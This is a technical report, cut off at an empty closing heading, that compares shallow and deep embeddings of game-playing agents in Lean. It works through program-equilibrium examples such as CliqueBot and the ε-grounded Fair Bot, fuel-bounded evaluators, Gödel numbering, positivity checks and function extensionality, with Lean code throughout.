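# Shallow and deep embeddings of agents in proof assistants

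## Two ways to write an agent down in a proof assistant

Shallow embedding and deep embedding are the two standard ways of representing one language inside another. This report is about a special case, representing an agent inside a proof assistant. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle/HOL, is a program that lets people write definitions and proofs in a formal language and checks every step. An agent here is anything that picks an action based on some information, such as a player in a game or a decision procedure in a philosopher's thought experiment.

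A shallow embedding defines the agent as a function in the proof assistant's own language, like addition or list reversal. A deep embedding defines the agent as a piece of syntax, an element of a datatype of programs, and adds an evaluator, a function or relation that specifies a program's output on a given input. The difference matters most when agents reason about one another, because one agent can inspect another's source code only if the formalization represents that code.

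### A game between programs

The running example is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below, with the row player's listed first.

| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
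|---|---|---|
| **Player plays C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player plays D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, so ordinary game theory predicts that both players defect. Each then gets 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. In the version between programs, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before choosing. A program can then make its cooperation depend on facts about the other program, which allows outcomes that the plain game rules out.

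### Datatypes, functions and propositions in Lean

Lean is both a programming language and a logic. An inductive datatype in Lean is a type that comes with a list of constructors, the operations that build its values. The two moves of the game make a very small one:

```lean
inductive Action where
  | C   -- cooperate
  | D   -- defect
```

Every value of the type comes from one of the constructors, and different constructors give different values. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Logical Verification* (Baanen, Bentkamp and colleagues, 2026) quotes Joseph Goguen's motto "No junk, no confusion" for these two properties.

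Functions go from one type to another, usually by cases on the constructors. Here is the row player's payoff:

```lean
def payoff : Action → Action → Int
  | .C, .C => 2
  | .C, .D => -1
  | .D, .C => 3
  | .D, .D => 0
```

A Lean function has to return a value for every input, so by convention Lean defines a number divided by zero as zero.

A proposition is a term of the type `Prop`, whether it is true or false, and a theorem is a proposition together with a proof that Lean has checked. That defection always pays more takes two lines:

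```lean
theorem defect_pays (a : Action) : payoff .C a < payoff .D a := by
  cases a <;> decide
```

The first line is the statement. The second splits it into cases for the two possible values of `a` and has Lean work out the comparison in each. In Lean, a proposition is a type whose elements are its proofs, so a false proposition is a type with no elements.

### Where the two terms come from

The names "deep embedding" and "shallow embedding" come from hardware verification. In *Experience with embedding hardware description languages in HOL*, Boulton, Gordon and colleagues (1992) described three Cambridge projects that each put a language for describing circuits into the proof assistant HOL. By their definition, a deep embedding uses terms of the logic to represent the syntax of circuit programs, and functions inside the logic assign meanings to those terms. In a shallow embedding, the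 logic contains only the meanings, and an interface outside the logic translates the circuit text into them.

Two of the three projects, those for the languages ELLA and Silage, used shallow embeddings. For instance, an ELLA inverter became a HOL function on signals, which are functions from times to the values hi and lo. The VHDL project used a deep embedding because its aim was to model VHDL's simulator, which interprets program texts.

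Boulton and colleagues described the drawbacks of both embeddings. A deep embedding needs datatypes and semantic functions before any proof can start, which is a lot of work for a large language. A shallow embedding avoids that work but has no variables that range over programs, so it offers no direct way to state that every program of a certain form has a certain property. The Silage project ran into this limit. Its members could prove by hand that every well-typed Silage expression translates into a HOL term of the matching type, but a machine proof would have needed a deep embedding because the theorem is about all expressions. They kept the shallow embedding because it was enough for proving particular programs equivalent. They also warned that the translator sits outside the logic, where no proof covers it. This is less of a concern for an agent written in Lean from the start, because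 there is no outside text to translate.

The terms soon spread beyond circuits. In *Certifying Machine Code Safety*, Wildmoser and Nipkow (2004) compared representing logical formulas as predicates of the proof assistant with representing them as a datatype. Baanen and colleagues describe a shallow embedding as "its own semantics." In *Deeper Shallow Embeddings*, Prinz, Kavvos and Lampropoulos (2022) credit the classification to the 1992 paper and explain that, in practice, a function can pattern match on a deeply embedded term but not on a shallowly embedded one, which is already a value of the host language.

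### One player, written twice

Consider a player called Mirror, which receives a forecast of the opponent's move and plays the same move. As a shallow embedding it is an ordinary function:

```lean
def mirror : Action → Action
  | .C => .C
  | .D => .D
```

The deep embedding first needs a language, and this one has three constructors. A program can play a fixed action, play whatever the opponent plays, or run a first program and then continue with a second or a third, depending on whether the first gives C.

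```lean
inductive Prog where
  | const  : Action → Prog
  | theirs : Prog
  | ifC    : Prog → Prog → Prog → Prog

def eval : Prog → Action → Action
  | .const a,   _ => a
  | .theirs,    x => x
  | .ifC p q r, x =>
      match eval p x with
      | .C => eval q x
      | .D => eval r x

def mirrorProg : Prog :=
  .ifC .theirs (.const .C) (.const .D)
```

On its own, `mirrorProg` is a tree with four nodes and does nothing. The evaluator gives it behaviour. On the forecast D, `eval` reaches the `ifC` clause, evaluates `.theirs` to D, moves to the third branch and returns D. (The single constructor `.theirs` would behave in the same way; the longer program shows the branching at work.)

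Nothing so far guarantees that the tree and the function are the same player. That takes an adequacy proof, a proof that a piece of syntax, when evaluated, behaves as the intended function does:

```lean
theorem mirror_adequate (x : Action) :
    eval mirrorProg x = mirror x := by
  cases x <;> rfl
```

Here `rfl` makes Lean compute both sides and compare them. The proof is short because the language is tiny and the evaluator always stops.

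### Why an evaluator may need fuel

`eval` stops because each recursive call works on a smaller piece of the program. This holds only because `eval` is given the forecast and doesn't have to compute it. In the game between programs, a player has to work out the forecast from the opponent's source code, and the obvious way is to run it. When Mirror meets Mirror, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) identifies this infinite regress as the problem with agents that simulate each other.

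Lean rejects a recursive definition of this kind unless the author can show that it terminates, because allowing nonterminating definitions could make the logic inconsistent. The Lean developers' post *Recursive definitions in Lean* illustrates this with a function that only calls itself. Such a function could have any return type, including 1 = 0, and would then count as a proof that 1 = 0.

The usual remedy is fuel, a number that limits how far the evaluator may go. Every nested call gets one unit less, and at zero the evaluator gives up and returns `none`:

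```lean
def run : Nat → Prog → Prog → Prog → Option Action
  | 0,     _,  _,   _          => none
  | _ + 1, _,  _,   .const a   => some a
  | n + 1, me, opp, .theirs    => run n opp me opp
  | n + 1, me, opp, .ifC p q r =>
      match run n me opp p with
      | some .C => run n me opp q
      | some .D => run n me opp r
      | none    => none
```

The expression `run n me opp p` evaluates the piece `p` with fuel `n` in the match of `me` against `opp`. The third clause swaps the two players and runs the opponent's whole program. Mirror needs three units of fuel against the program `.const .C`, one each for `ifC`, `.theirs` and the opponent's constant. The result is `none` with fuel 2 and `some .C` with fuel 3 or more. Mirror against Mirror uses two units on every round of the regress and returns `none` however much fuel it gets.

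The technique is standard in programming-language theory. *Mechanized semantics* (2010) uses it for a language with loops, where the evaluator returns either a final state or a value meaning "insufficient recursion depth". The crucial property is monotonicity, which means that once some amount of fuel yields an answer, more fuel yields the same one. Theorems therefore don't need to specify the amount of fuel. "This program plays C" means that some amount of fuel returns C, which is how Duclaux and colleagues define a play in their Lean formalization, and "this program never answers" means that every amount returns `none`. *Big-Stop Semantics* (2025) similarly observes that quantifying over the counter captures every finite prefix of a computation. If programs can also crash, the evaluator needs another outcome, as in *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (2026), which distinguishes "out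 of fuel" from "stuck".

Instead of using fuel, an author can describe evaluation by an inductive predicate, which is a relation given by rules of the form "program p in situation s may end with result r". A program that loops forever then has no result. Lean also accepts some recursive functions into `Option` without a termination proof. According to the Lean reference manual, a call to such a function is not definitionally equal to its result, so the author has to rewrite with theorems that Lean generates instead of relying on computation.

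### Same behaviour, different text

Here are two players that always cooperate:

```lean
def coopA : Prog := .const .C
def coopB : Prog := .ifC .theirs (.const .C) (.const .C)

theorem same_play (x : Action) : eval coopA x = eval coopB x := by
  cases x <;> rfl

theorem different_text : coopA ≠ coopB := by
  simp [coopA, coopB]
```

The second looks at the forecast and cooperates regardless. Both theorems hold at once. A property is extensional if it depends only on what a function outputs for each input, and intensional if it depends on how the program is written, for example on its text, length or running time. Both players have the extensional property of cooperating on every forecast, but only `coopA` has the intensional property of consisting of a single constructor.

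Which properties count as extensional depends on the evaluator. Under `run`, the two players behave differently against Mirror. `coopA` cooperates, but `coopB` never returns a move because it first tries to compute a forecast that it would not use.

A shallow embedding keeps only the extensional side. The two cooperators, written as Lean functions from forecasts to actions, are provably equal by function extensionality. The Silage project relied on the same feature of HOL. Its members took a digital filter and a faster version with different text, and proved the theorem F1 = F2. That result is ideal for an engineer who wants to swap one filter for the other, but less welcome to someone whose agents are supposed to read each other's code.

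The simplest such agent is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz each published a version, and Barasz and colleagues named the agent. CliqueBot can obtain its own source code for the comparison by quining, a standard self-reference technique. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 0, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

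CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects against any program whose text differs from its own, including `coopA`, `coopB`, and a program that behaves exactly as CliqueBot does but is written slightly differently. Its behaviour depends only on an intensional property of its input, so a good test of an encoding of agents is whether it can express CliqueBot.

### Programs as numbers

Some theorems about agents also require encoding programs as numbers. The agents of Barasz and colleagues act on what they can prove in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, and a sentence of arithmetic can refer only to numbers. To state claims about programs in arithmetic, one assigns each program a number, its Gödel code, from which the program can be recovered. Formulas and proofs get codes in the same way.

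For the three-constructor language a few lines suffice. Let `.const .C` have code 1, `.const .D` code 2 and `.theirs` code 3. If `p`, `q` and `r` have codes *a*, *b* and *c*, let `.ifC p q r` have code 2^*a* · 3^*b* · 5^*c*. Then `mirrorProg` has the code

2³ · 3¹ · 5² = 600,

and `coopB` has the code 2³ · 3¹ · 5¹ = 120. Decoding works because a number has only one factorization into primes: 600 gives back the exponents 3, 1 and 2, hence `.theirs`, `.const .C` and `.const .D`. Facts about syntax turn into facts about numbers. A program in this language begins with `ifC` exactly when 30 divides its code, and CliqueBot's test becomes the question whether two numbers are equal.

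The numbering is a convention. If the exponents were assigned to the primes in the opposite order, `mirrorProg` would have the code 1500. Barasz and colleagues remark that two CliqueBots written with different numbering schemes would defect against each other. Codes built from prime powers also grow very fast, and a program that uses `mirrorProg` as the condition of another `ifC` has a code of more than 180 digits. Practical formalizations use more compact schemes, such as the program codes already defined in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The size matters little in proofs, since a theorem about all codes can be proved without writing any of them out.

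## Agents written as native functions

An agent written as a Lean function needs no separate language, evaluator or fuel. The author chooses a type for the agent and can start proving theorems about it. Three types are common:

```lean
abbrev Rule (Obs : Type) := Obs → Action
abbrev Strategy := List (Action × Action) → PMF Action
abbrev Environment (Obs Outcome : Type) := (Obs → Action) → Outcome
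```

A `Rule` maps an observation to an action. Mirror is a rule whose observation is a forecast. A `Strategy` maps the history of a repeated game to a probability distribution over actions, represented by Mathlib's `PMF` type. The history lists both players' moves in each round. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move, is a strategy that always assigns probability 1 to a single action. An `Environment` takes a rule as its argument and returns an outcome, so it can apply the rule to several observations, including some that the agent never makes.

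The `Environment` type matches a view in decision theory that a fair test of an agent should depend on the agent's behaviour. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld said that most people probably agree with this condition, though he thinks it isn't enough. Filan's example of an unfair problem is an observer who works out which decision theory an agent runs, punches the agent if it runs the wrong one and otherwise pays it $1 million. An `Environment` can't do this, because it can only apply the rule and use the resulting actions.

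In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, usually sending the environment one action at a time. The standard model is the Markov decision process, where each action earns a reward and leads to a random next state. TorchLean's Lean module *Finite Discounted MDPs* has a type for deterministic policies over finitely many states and actions. Elsewhere in TorchLean, the environment is a probability kernel, which assigns a distribution over next states to each state-action pair. Schäffeler's *Theory MDP_reward* does the same in Isabelle/HOL, with plain functions for transitions and rewards.

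### Proving that defection is dominant

The theorem `defect_pays` compared two actions. The corresponding theorem about agents covers every pair of rules and every type of observations:

```lean
theorem defect_dominant {Obs : Type} (p q : Obs → Action) (o : Obs) :
    payoff (p o) (q o) ≤ payoff .D (q o) := by
  cases p o <;> cases q o <;> decide
```

A player with rule `p` would earn at least as much by defecting, whatever the opponent `q` does. The proof has four cases: 2 ≤ 3, −1 ≤ 0, 3 ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ 0. Variables that range over functions are enough to state this, because dominance is a claim about behaviour.

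Environments that take the rule as an argument need just as little work. In the next one, the same rule plays on both sides of the game:

```lean
def twins (p : Unit → Action) : Int := payoff (p ()) (p ())

theorem twins_reward_C : twins (fun _ => .D) < twins (fun _ => .C) := by
  decide
```

The type `Unit` has a single value, so observing it gives the rule no information. A cooperating rule earns 2 and a defecting rule earns 0. This is consistent with `defect_dominant`, which holds the opponent's rule fixed while the player's action changes.

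### Formalizations that need only behaviour

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that two classic learning algorithms, Q-learning and linear temporal difference learning, converge. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates q(s, a) of the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Linear temporal difference learning estimates how good each state is under a fixed policy, using a weighted sum of the state's features.

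The Q-learning theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed policy, and a chain of state-action pairs that is irreducible (every pair can eventually lead to every other) and aperiodic (returns to a pair don't follow a fixed cycle). The step size at time t is 1/(t+2)^ν for some ν between 2/3 and 1. Under these conditions, the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1.

In Zhang's mathematical setup the policy is a function π that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its effect on the sequence of states goes through a single matrix,

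P_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a),

where p is the environment's transition probability. Two policies with different source code and equal action probabilities produce the same matrix, so a proof about convergence has no use for the source code. The learner is a native function too. Zhang's Lean code defines the temporal-difference update as a function of the current weights and a pair of successive states, and marks it `noncomputable`, the keyword for definitions that Lean cannot compile into a running program. A shallowly embedded agent therefore doesn't have to be a program at all. Authors who want to run their agents can choose other number types: *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean* describes a library in which every definition becomes computable when the probabilities are rational numbers.

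The proof work went into probability theory. Proving one formula for a conditional expectation, which Zhang calls straightforward for humans, took about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project. The main results listed in the accompanying library, Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean*, concern matrices, Markov chains, martingales and the learning algorithms.

Aumann's agreement theorem, from 1976, concerns two agents who start with the same prior probabilities and receive different information. If their posterior probabilities for an event A are common knowledge between them, those posteriors are equal. The standard statement models an agent's information as a partition of the possible states into cells, where the agent learns only which cell contains the true state. Let M be the smallest set that contains the true state and is a union of cells for both agents. Because the posteriors are common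 knowledge, the first agent's posterior for A is the same number q₁ in each of that agent's cells inside M. Summing over those cells gives Pr(A ∩ M) = q₁ · Pr(M). The same sum for the second agent gives Pr(A ∩ M) = q₂ · Pr(M), so q₁ = q₂ (assuming that M has positive probability).

The proof of Aumann's agreement theorem uses the agents' partitions and common prior, so it doesn't matter how an agent calculates its posterior. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains a Lean formalization of the theorem, which people cleaned up by hand, and a second version for p-belief, which replaces knowledge with belief of probability at least p. Both started as output of the automated prover AxiomProver. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was unsure what the Lean proof had added. In a comment under his post *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, he pointed out that people had understood the need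 for a common prior for half a century.

The third example, Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake*, formalizes a wrapper through which agents that cannot read one another's code make binding commitments. The games have the structure of a Stag Hunt, where each player does best if both cooperate but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Ondras proved that, with the wrapper, attesting "Cooperate" weakly dominates attesting "Defect", meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. A wrapper could achieve this by carrying out cooperation only when every player has attested it, so that nobody cooperates alone. The result covers all two-player games with the Stag Hunt ordering and a class of games with more players.

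Behaviour is enough here because the guarantee depends on the attestations and on an oracle that the agents trust. Ondras made this trust an explicit assumption in Lean through a `TrustedOracle` interface with a truthfulness condition, and gave one example that satisfies the condition and one that fails it. Ondras also confirmed in Lean that the proofs depend only on Lean's standard axioms. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* turns this kind of check into a regression test for all 56 declarations of a similar development.

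### An agent type that Lean rejects

In the game between programs, each player takes the other player as its input. The obvious way to write this with native functions is a structure with one field:

```lean
structure Agent where
  act : Agent → Action
```

Lean rejects the declaration with the error that the first argument of the constructor `Agent.mk` "has a non positive occurrence of the datatypes being declared". Sørby (2021) met the same error while porting Rust code to Lean, and Jannis Limperg explained the rule: the type being defined may not appear to the left of an arrow inside the type of a constructor's argument. `Agent → Action` breaks this rule. The constructor `ifC : Prog → Prog → Prog → Prog` is fine because its arrows only separate one argument from the next. Inoue (2025), in *positive vs strictly positive occurrence*, tried a field of type `(Bar → Nat) → Nat`, and Lean rejected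 it even though `Bar` is to the left of two arrows and the two reversals arguably cancel.

The check protects the logic. Suppose that Lean accepted `Agent`. One could then define an agent that does the opposite of what its opponent does against itself:

```lean
def opposite : Action → Action
  | .C => .D
  | .D => .C

def contrary : Agent := ⟨fun x => opposite (x.act x)⟩
```

If `contrary` played against a copy of itself, it would have to play the opposite of the action it plays. C would then equal D, and from that Lean could prove any proposition. A termination check on recursive calls would not catch this, because the definition of `contrary` never calls itself by name. F*'s *Inductive type definitions*, part of the documentation for another proof-oriented language, demonstrates the danger with the positivity check switched off. F* accepts a function that applies its argument to itself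 as terminating, but the function loops forever when it receives itself.

### Why some behaviour is always missing

A cleverer declaration wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose that `Agent` is any type at all, and that `act a b` is the action of agent `a` against agent `b`. Cantor's diagonal argument proves that some function from agents to actions is the behaviour of no agent:

```lean
theorem opposite_ne (a : Action) : a ≠ opposite a := by
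  cases a <;> simp [opposite]

theorem missing_behaviour {Agent : Type} (act : Agent → Agent → Action) :
    ∃ f : Agent → Action, ∀ a, act a ≠ f := by
  refine ⟨fun x => opposite (act x x), fun a h => ?_⟩
  have key := congrFun h a
  exact opposite_ne (act a a) key
```

The missing function `f` sends each agent `x` to the opposite of what `x` plays against itself. If some agent `a` behaved like `f`, then applying both to `a` would give `act a a = opposite (act a a)`, which `opposite_ne` rules out. A small case with three agents makes the construction visible:

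| | Against AlwaysC | Against AlwaysD | Against CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlwaysC** | C | C | C |
| **AlwaysD** | D | D | D |
| **CliqueBot** | D | D | C |
| **Missing behaviour** | D | C | D |

The diagonal from the top left is C, D, C. Swapping C and D in it gives the last row, which differs from AlwaysC's row in the first column, from AlwaysD's in the second and from CliqueBot's in the third. Adding a fourth agent with this behaviour also adds a fourth column, and the same construction then gives a row that differs from all four agents' rows.

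The proof uses only one fact about actions, that `opposite` never returns its input. *Abstraction in Equation* (Wood, 2021) states the argument in Lean 3 for sequences, replacing `opposite` with an arbitrary map that has no fixed point. Two actions are enough for such a map to exist.

The theorem doesn't depend on what an agent is, so it also applies to deep embeddings. The game-theoretic definitions of Duclaux and colleagues, for example, use a finite set of programs that all halt against one another and a function that returns one program's action against another. Whatever set they choose, there is some way of responding to its members that no program in it implements. If programs may run forever, a contrary program can exist, but it never returns an action against itself. The theorem does allow a type of agents that take one another as input and have only some of the possible behaviours.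 A shallow embedding has to define such a type in a way that passes the positivity check.

### Agents in levels

One way is to sort the agents into levels and let each agent read only agents from a lower level:

```lean
def Level : Nat → Type
  | 0     => Action
  | n + 1 => Level n → Action

def tester : Level 2 := fun (opp : Action → Action) =>
  match opp .C, opp .D with
  | .C, .D => .C
  | _,  _  => .D
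```

An agent at level 0 is an action. Level 1 contains Mirror, `opposite` and the two constant rules. The agent `tester`, at level 2, runs its opponent on both forecasts and cooperates only with Mirror. Lean accepts the definition of `Level` because it is an ordinary recursion on a number. There are 2 agents at level 0, 4 at level 1, 16 at level 2 and 65,536 at level 3.

Levels work well when one player moves with knowledge of the other. For example, a level-0 player facing Mirror chooses an action knowing that Mirror will copy it. That player earns 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so cooperating is better. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld made the same point about programs submitted in sequence, where a program that runs its opponent and copies the result gives the opponent a reason to cooperate, as long as the opponent's author chooses second.

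The weakness is that an agent cannot play against another agent of its own level. The expression `tester tester` is a type error, since `tester` expects a level-1 agent. A version in which agents can read every lower level has the same problem. In each match only one player reads the other, so a symmetric game between two copies of one program cannot be stated.

### Simulation with a random stopping chance

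In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a way for two programs to simulate each other without an endless regress. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the result. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) calls it the ε-grounded Fair Bot. When two of them play each other, each call has probability ε of cooperating outright, which ends the chain of simulations. With probability 1 some call eventually does this, and every call above it copies the cooperation.

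The payoffs of the running example show why an opponent should cooperate too. They amount to −1, plus 1 if the player defects, plus 3 if the other player cooperates. Suppose that an opponent defects against the Fair Bot with probability q. The simulated opponent also defects with probability q, so the Fair Bot defects with probability (1 − ε)q. The opponent's expected payoff is

−1 + q + 3(1 − (1 − ε)q) = 2 − (2 − 3ε)q.

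This is highest when q = 0 for any ε below 2/3, so two Fair Bots are in equilibrium. Unlike with CliqueBot, the wording of the opponent's program makes no difference.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* writes the Fair Bot as a short Python class that ends by returning `opponent(self)`. Lean's types block this line for the same reason as before: the player would be a function that takes players as input. A shallow version has to move the recursion out of the players. Each player becomes a plain response to a forecast, and a separate function counts the simulations:

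```lean
def play (first : Action) :
    Nat → (Action → Action) → (Action → Action) → Action
  | 0,     _, _ => first
  | n + 1, p, q => p (play first n q p)

theorem mirrors_cooperate (n : Nat) : play .C n mirror mirror = .C := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih => simp [play, ih, mirror]
```

Here `n` is the number of simulations before the chain stops, and `first` is the action at the bottom. To recover the Fair Bot, one draws `n` at random, with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ · ε for each value, and uses Mirror as the response. The theorem covers every `n`, so the two players cooperate with probability 1. Drawing `n` in advance also avoids having to define what a Lean function returns when the coin flips never stop the chain, which has probability zero.

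The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 for ε = 0.01. Filan called these nested simulations a little wasteful. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a clever compiler could sample the depth directly instead of making the nested calls.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) showed in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that halting becomes an obstacle with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise simulates neither, the number of simulations can double at every step. Let f(t) be the probability that the simulations go at most t levels deep. Then f(0) = ε and f(t) = ε + (1 − ε) · f(t − 1)², and for ε below 1/2, f(t) never rises above ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the programs halt with probability at most 1/9.

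Each program draws its simulation depth at the start. It reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε, and this count, T, is its time step. It then runs all the programs on the same sequence with some of the initial numbers removed, which puts them on earlier time steps, so the calls go at most T levels deep. Finally, it applies a policy to the list of simulated actions. Like `Strategy` above, the policy maps histories to distributions over actions, so a programmer can turn a strategy for a repeated game into a player for a one-shot game. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and for small ε the expected running time is infinite unless the programs store and reuse results.

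If the programs share their random numbers, they can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Without shared numbers they can't always do so. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Full cooperation is an equilibrium with shared randomness but not without it. In the latter case, a pirate can choose to defect only on later time steps, and the others detect this only when their own time steps are later still. At least one of them misses it often enough to make defecting worthwhile, since both must hire a lawyer to punish the defector.

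The impossibility result covers every program that uses its opponents' code only by running it, a class that Cooper and colleagues call simulationist. They proved that each such program is effectively assigned a random time step and can observe deviations only on earlier steps. Random stopping therefore brings back the levels, and which program reads which is determined at random.

Simulationist programs can still do more than the response functions in `play`, because they can run an opponent against a third program, for instance to find out how the opponent treats an unconditional defector. The function `play` fixes in advance which agents meet, and a response function receives only a single action, so it has no opponent to run.

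## Why a function cannot read another function's source code

A Lean function that takes another function as its argument can call it on any input, as `tester` does with its opponent. But it always gives the same result for two opponents that behave in the same way, however differently their authors wrote them. The reason is function extensionality, the principle that two functions with equal outputs on every input are equal. Lean's library proves it under the name `funext`, which in simplified form reads:

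```lean
theorem funext {f g : α → β} (h : ∀ x, f x = g x) : f = g
```

Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Axioms and Computation* contrasts the extensional view of functions with an intensional view, which treats functions as algorithms. On the intensional view, two functions can differ even if they give the same output for every input.

### How Lean proves function extensionality

Lean derives `funext` from quotient types. A quotient type takes an existing type and makes some of its elements equal. The Lean Language Reference's *Quotients* uses the integers as an example. A pair of natural numbers (n, k) can represent n − k, so (4, 7) and (1, 4) both represent −3. The quotient makes all pairs with the same difference equal.

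In Lean, `Quot r` is the quotient of a type by a relation `r`, and `Quot.mk r a` is the element `a` placed in the quotient. The axiom `Quot.sound` makes `Quot.mk r a` equal to `Quot.mk r b` whenever `r` relates `a` to `b`. `Quot.lift` defines a function on the quotient from a function on the original type and a proof that the original function returns equal results on related elements.

For function extensionality, the original type is a type of functions, and the relation is having the same outputs:

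```lean
def sameOutputs {α β : Type} (f g : α → β) : Prop := ∀ x, f x = g x

def applyQ {α β : Type} (q : Quot (@sameOutputs α β)) (x : α) : β :=
  Quot.lift (fun f => f x) (fun _ _ h => h x) q

theorem funext_again {α β : Type} {f g : α → β}
    (h : ∀ x, f x = g x) : f = g := by
  show applyQ (Quot.mk sameOutputs f) = applyQ (Quot.mk sameOutputs g)
  exact congrArg applyQ (Quot.sound h)
```

The function `applyQ` applies an element of the quotient to an input `x`. Lean accepts it because related functions have equal outputs at `x` by definition. Suppose `f` and `g` agree on every input. Then `Quot.sound` proves that their images in the quotient are equal, so `applyQ` maps those images to equal functions. Since `applyQ (Quot.mk sameOutputs f)` reduces to `f`, and the same expression with `g` reduces to `g`, it follows that `f = g`.

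The reduction has to happen by computation. The Lean Language Reference explains that a theorem stating the same equation would not be enough, because the author would have to rewrite with it inside a function body, which already requires function extensionality.

### The no-inspection lemma

The consequence for agents takes two lines:

```lean
theorem no_inspection {α β γ : Type} (F : (α → β) → γ) {f g : α → β}
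    (h : ∀ x, f x = g x) : F f = F g := congrArg F (funext h)
```

Here `F` is anything that takes a function as input, such as a player that receives its opponent. If `f` and `g` agree on every input, `funext` makes them equal, so `F` returns the same result for both. The lemma places no condition on how `F` works, so it also covers every `Environment`, which must give the same outcome to two rules that choose the same action on every observation.

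The two unconditional cooperators show what this excludes. When they are syntax, a player can tell them apart:

```lean
deriving instance DecidableEq for Action
deriving instance DecidableEq for Prog

def fanOfA (p : Prog) : Action := if p = coopA then .C else .D

example : fanOfA coopA = .C := by simp [fanOfA]
example : fanOfA coopB = .D := by simp [fanOfA, coopA, coopB]
```

The first two lines ask Lean to generate a procedure that compares two programs constructor by constructor. The player `fanOfA` applies CliqueBot's test with `coopA` as the text to look for. It cooperates with `coopA` and defects against `coopB`. As native functions, the cooperators look like this:

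```lean
def coopFn1 : Action → Action := fun _ => .C

def coopFn2 : Action → Action
  | .C => .C
  | .D => .C

theorem coop_agree (x : Action) : coopFn1 x = coopFn2 x := by
  cases x <;> rfl

theorem no_fan (F : (Action → Action) → Action) :
    F coopFn1 = F coopFn2 := no_inspection F coop_agree
```

If opponents are native functions, then by `no_fan` every player, including CliqueBot itself, either cooperates with both CliqueBot and a reworded copy that behaves the same way, or defects against both.

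For the same reason, `F` can't return other intensional properties of its opponent, such as the length of its code, its running time, or the place where it calls another agent. Surgery on a program would require finding that place.

Lean's type checker does distinguish the two cooperators. It rejects `rfl` as a proof of `coopFn1 = coopFn2` because `rfl` requires definitional equality, which Lean checks by computation. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Functions*, two functions are definitionally equal, to a first approximation, if they implement the same algorithm. A checker that compared functions by their outputs would have to prove arbitrary theorems. Vaishnav's *Lean4Less* points out that type checking becomes undecidable if every provable equality counts as definitional, since an equation can encode the halting problem. But the rejection of `rfl` is an error message, and Lean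 has no proposition stating that two terms are not definitionally equal. The only equality a theorem can mention is the one for which `funext` holds.

### Testing whether two functions are equal

The lemma doesn't prevent a function from depending on the whole behaviour of its opponent. With classical logic, Lean accepts a player that tests whether its opponent is equal to a given function. Suppose that the opponents are functions of the round number:

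```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def behavesLike (target opp : Nat → Action) : Action :=
  if opp = target then .C else .D
```

An `if` in Lean needs a value of the type `Decidable`, which records whether its condition is true or false. A proof that the condition is one or the other is not enough. Lean's choice axiom supplies the value, because it turns a proof that a type has an element into an element of that type. The type `Decidable (opp = target)` always has an element, since every proposition is true or false. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* stresses that definitions made this way have no computational content, which is why Lean requires the keyword `noncomputable`.

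Theorems about `behavesLike` are still easy to prove. For example, it cooperates exactly when `opp` and `target` choose the same action in every round. It is a version of CliqueBot without the main weakness, since rewording an opponent makes no difference. However, nobody can run it. For any computer program, we can define an opponent that plays D in round n if the program has halted within n steps, and C otherwise. This opponent equals the constant cooperator exactly when the program runs forever, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

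The test is computable when there are finitely many inputs. Two functions from `Action` to `Action` are equal if they agree on C and on D, and `tester` recognizes Mirror by calling its argument on both.

It is even possible to go from a function back to a program:

```lean
def reify (f : Action → Action) : Prog :=
  .ifC .theirs (.const (f .C)) (.const (f .D))

theorem eval_reify (f : Action → Action) (x : Action) :
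    eval (reify f) x = f x := by
  cases x <;> rfl

example : reify (eval coopA) = coopB := rfl
```

`reify` calls `f` on both forecasts and writes the answers into a fixed template. The theorem proves adequacy for every function from forecasts to actions. But `reify` may not return the program that the author wrote. In the last line, `eval` turns `coopA` into a function, and `reify` turns that function into `coopB`. The no-inspection lemma applies to `reify` too, so `reify` must return the same program for both cooperators.

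### Type theories without function extensionality

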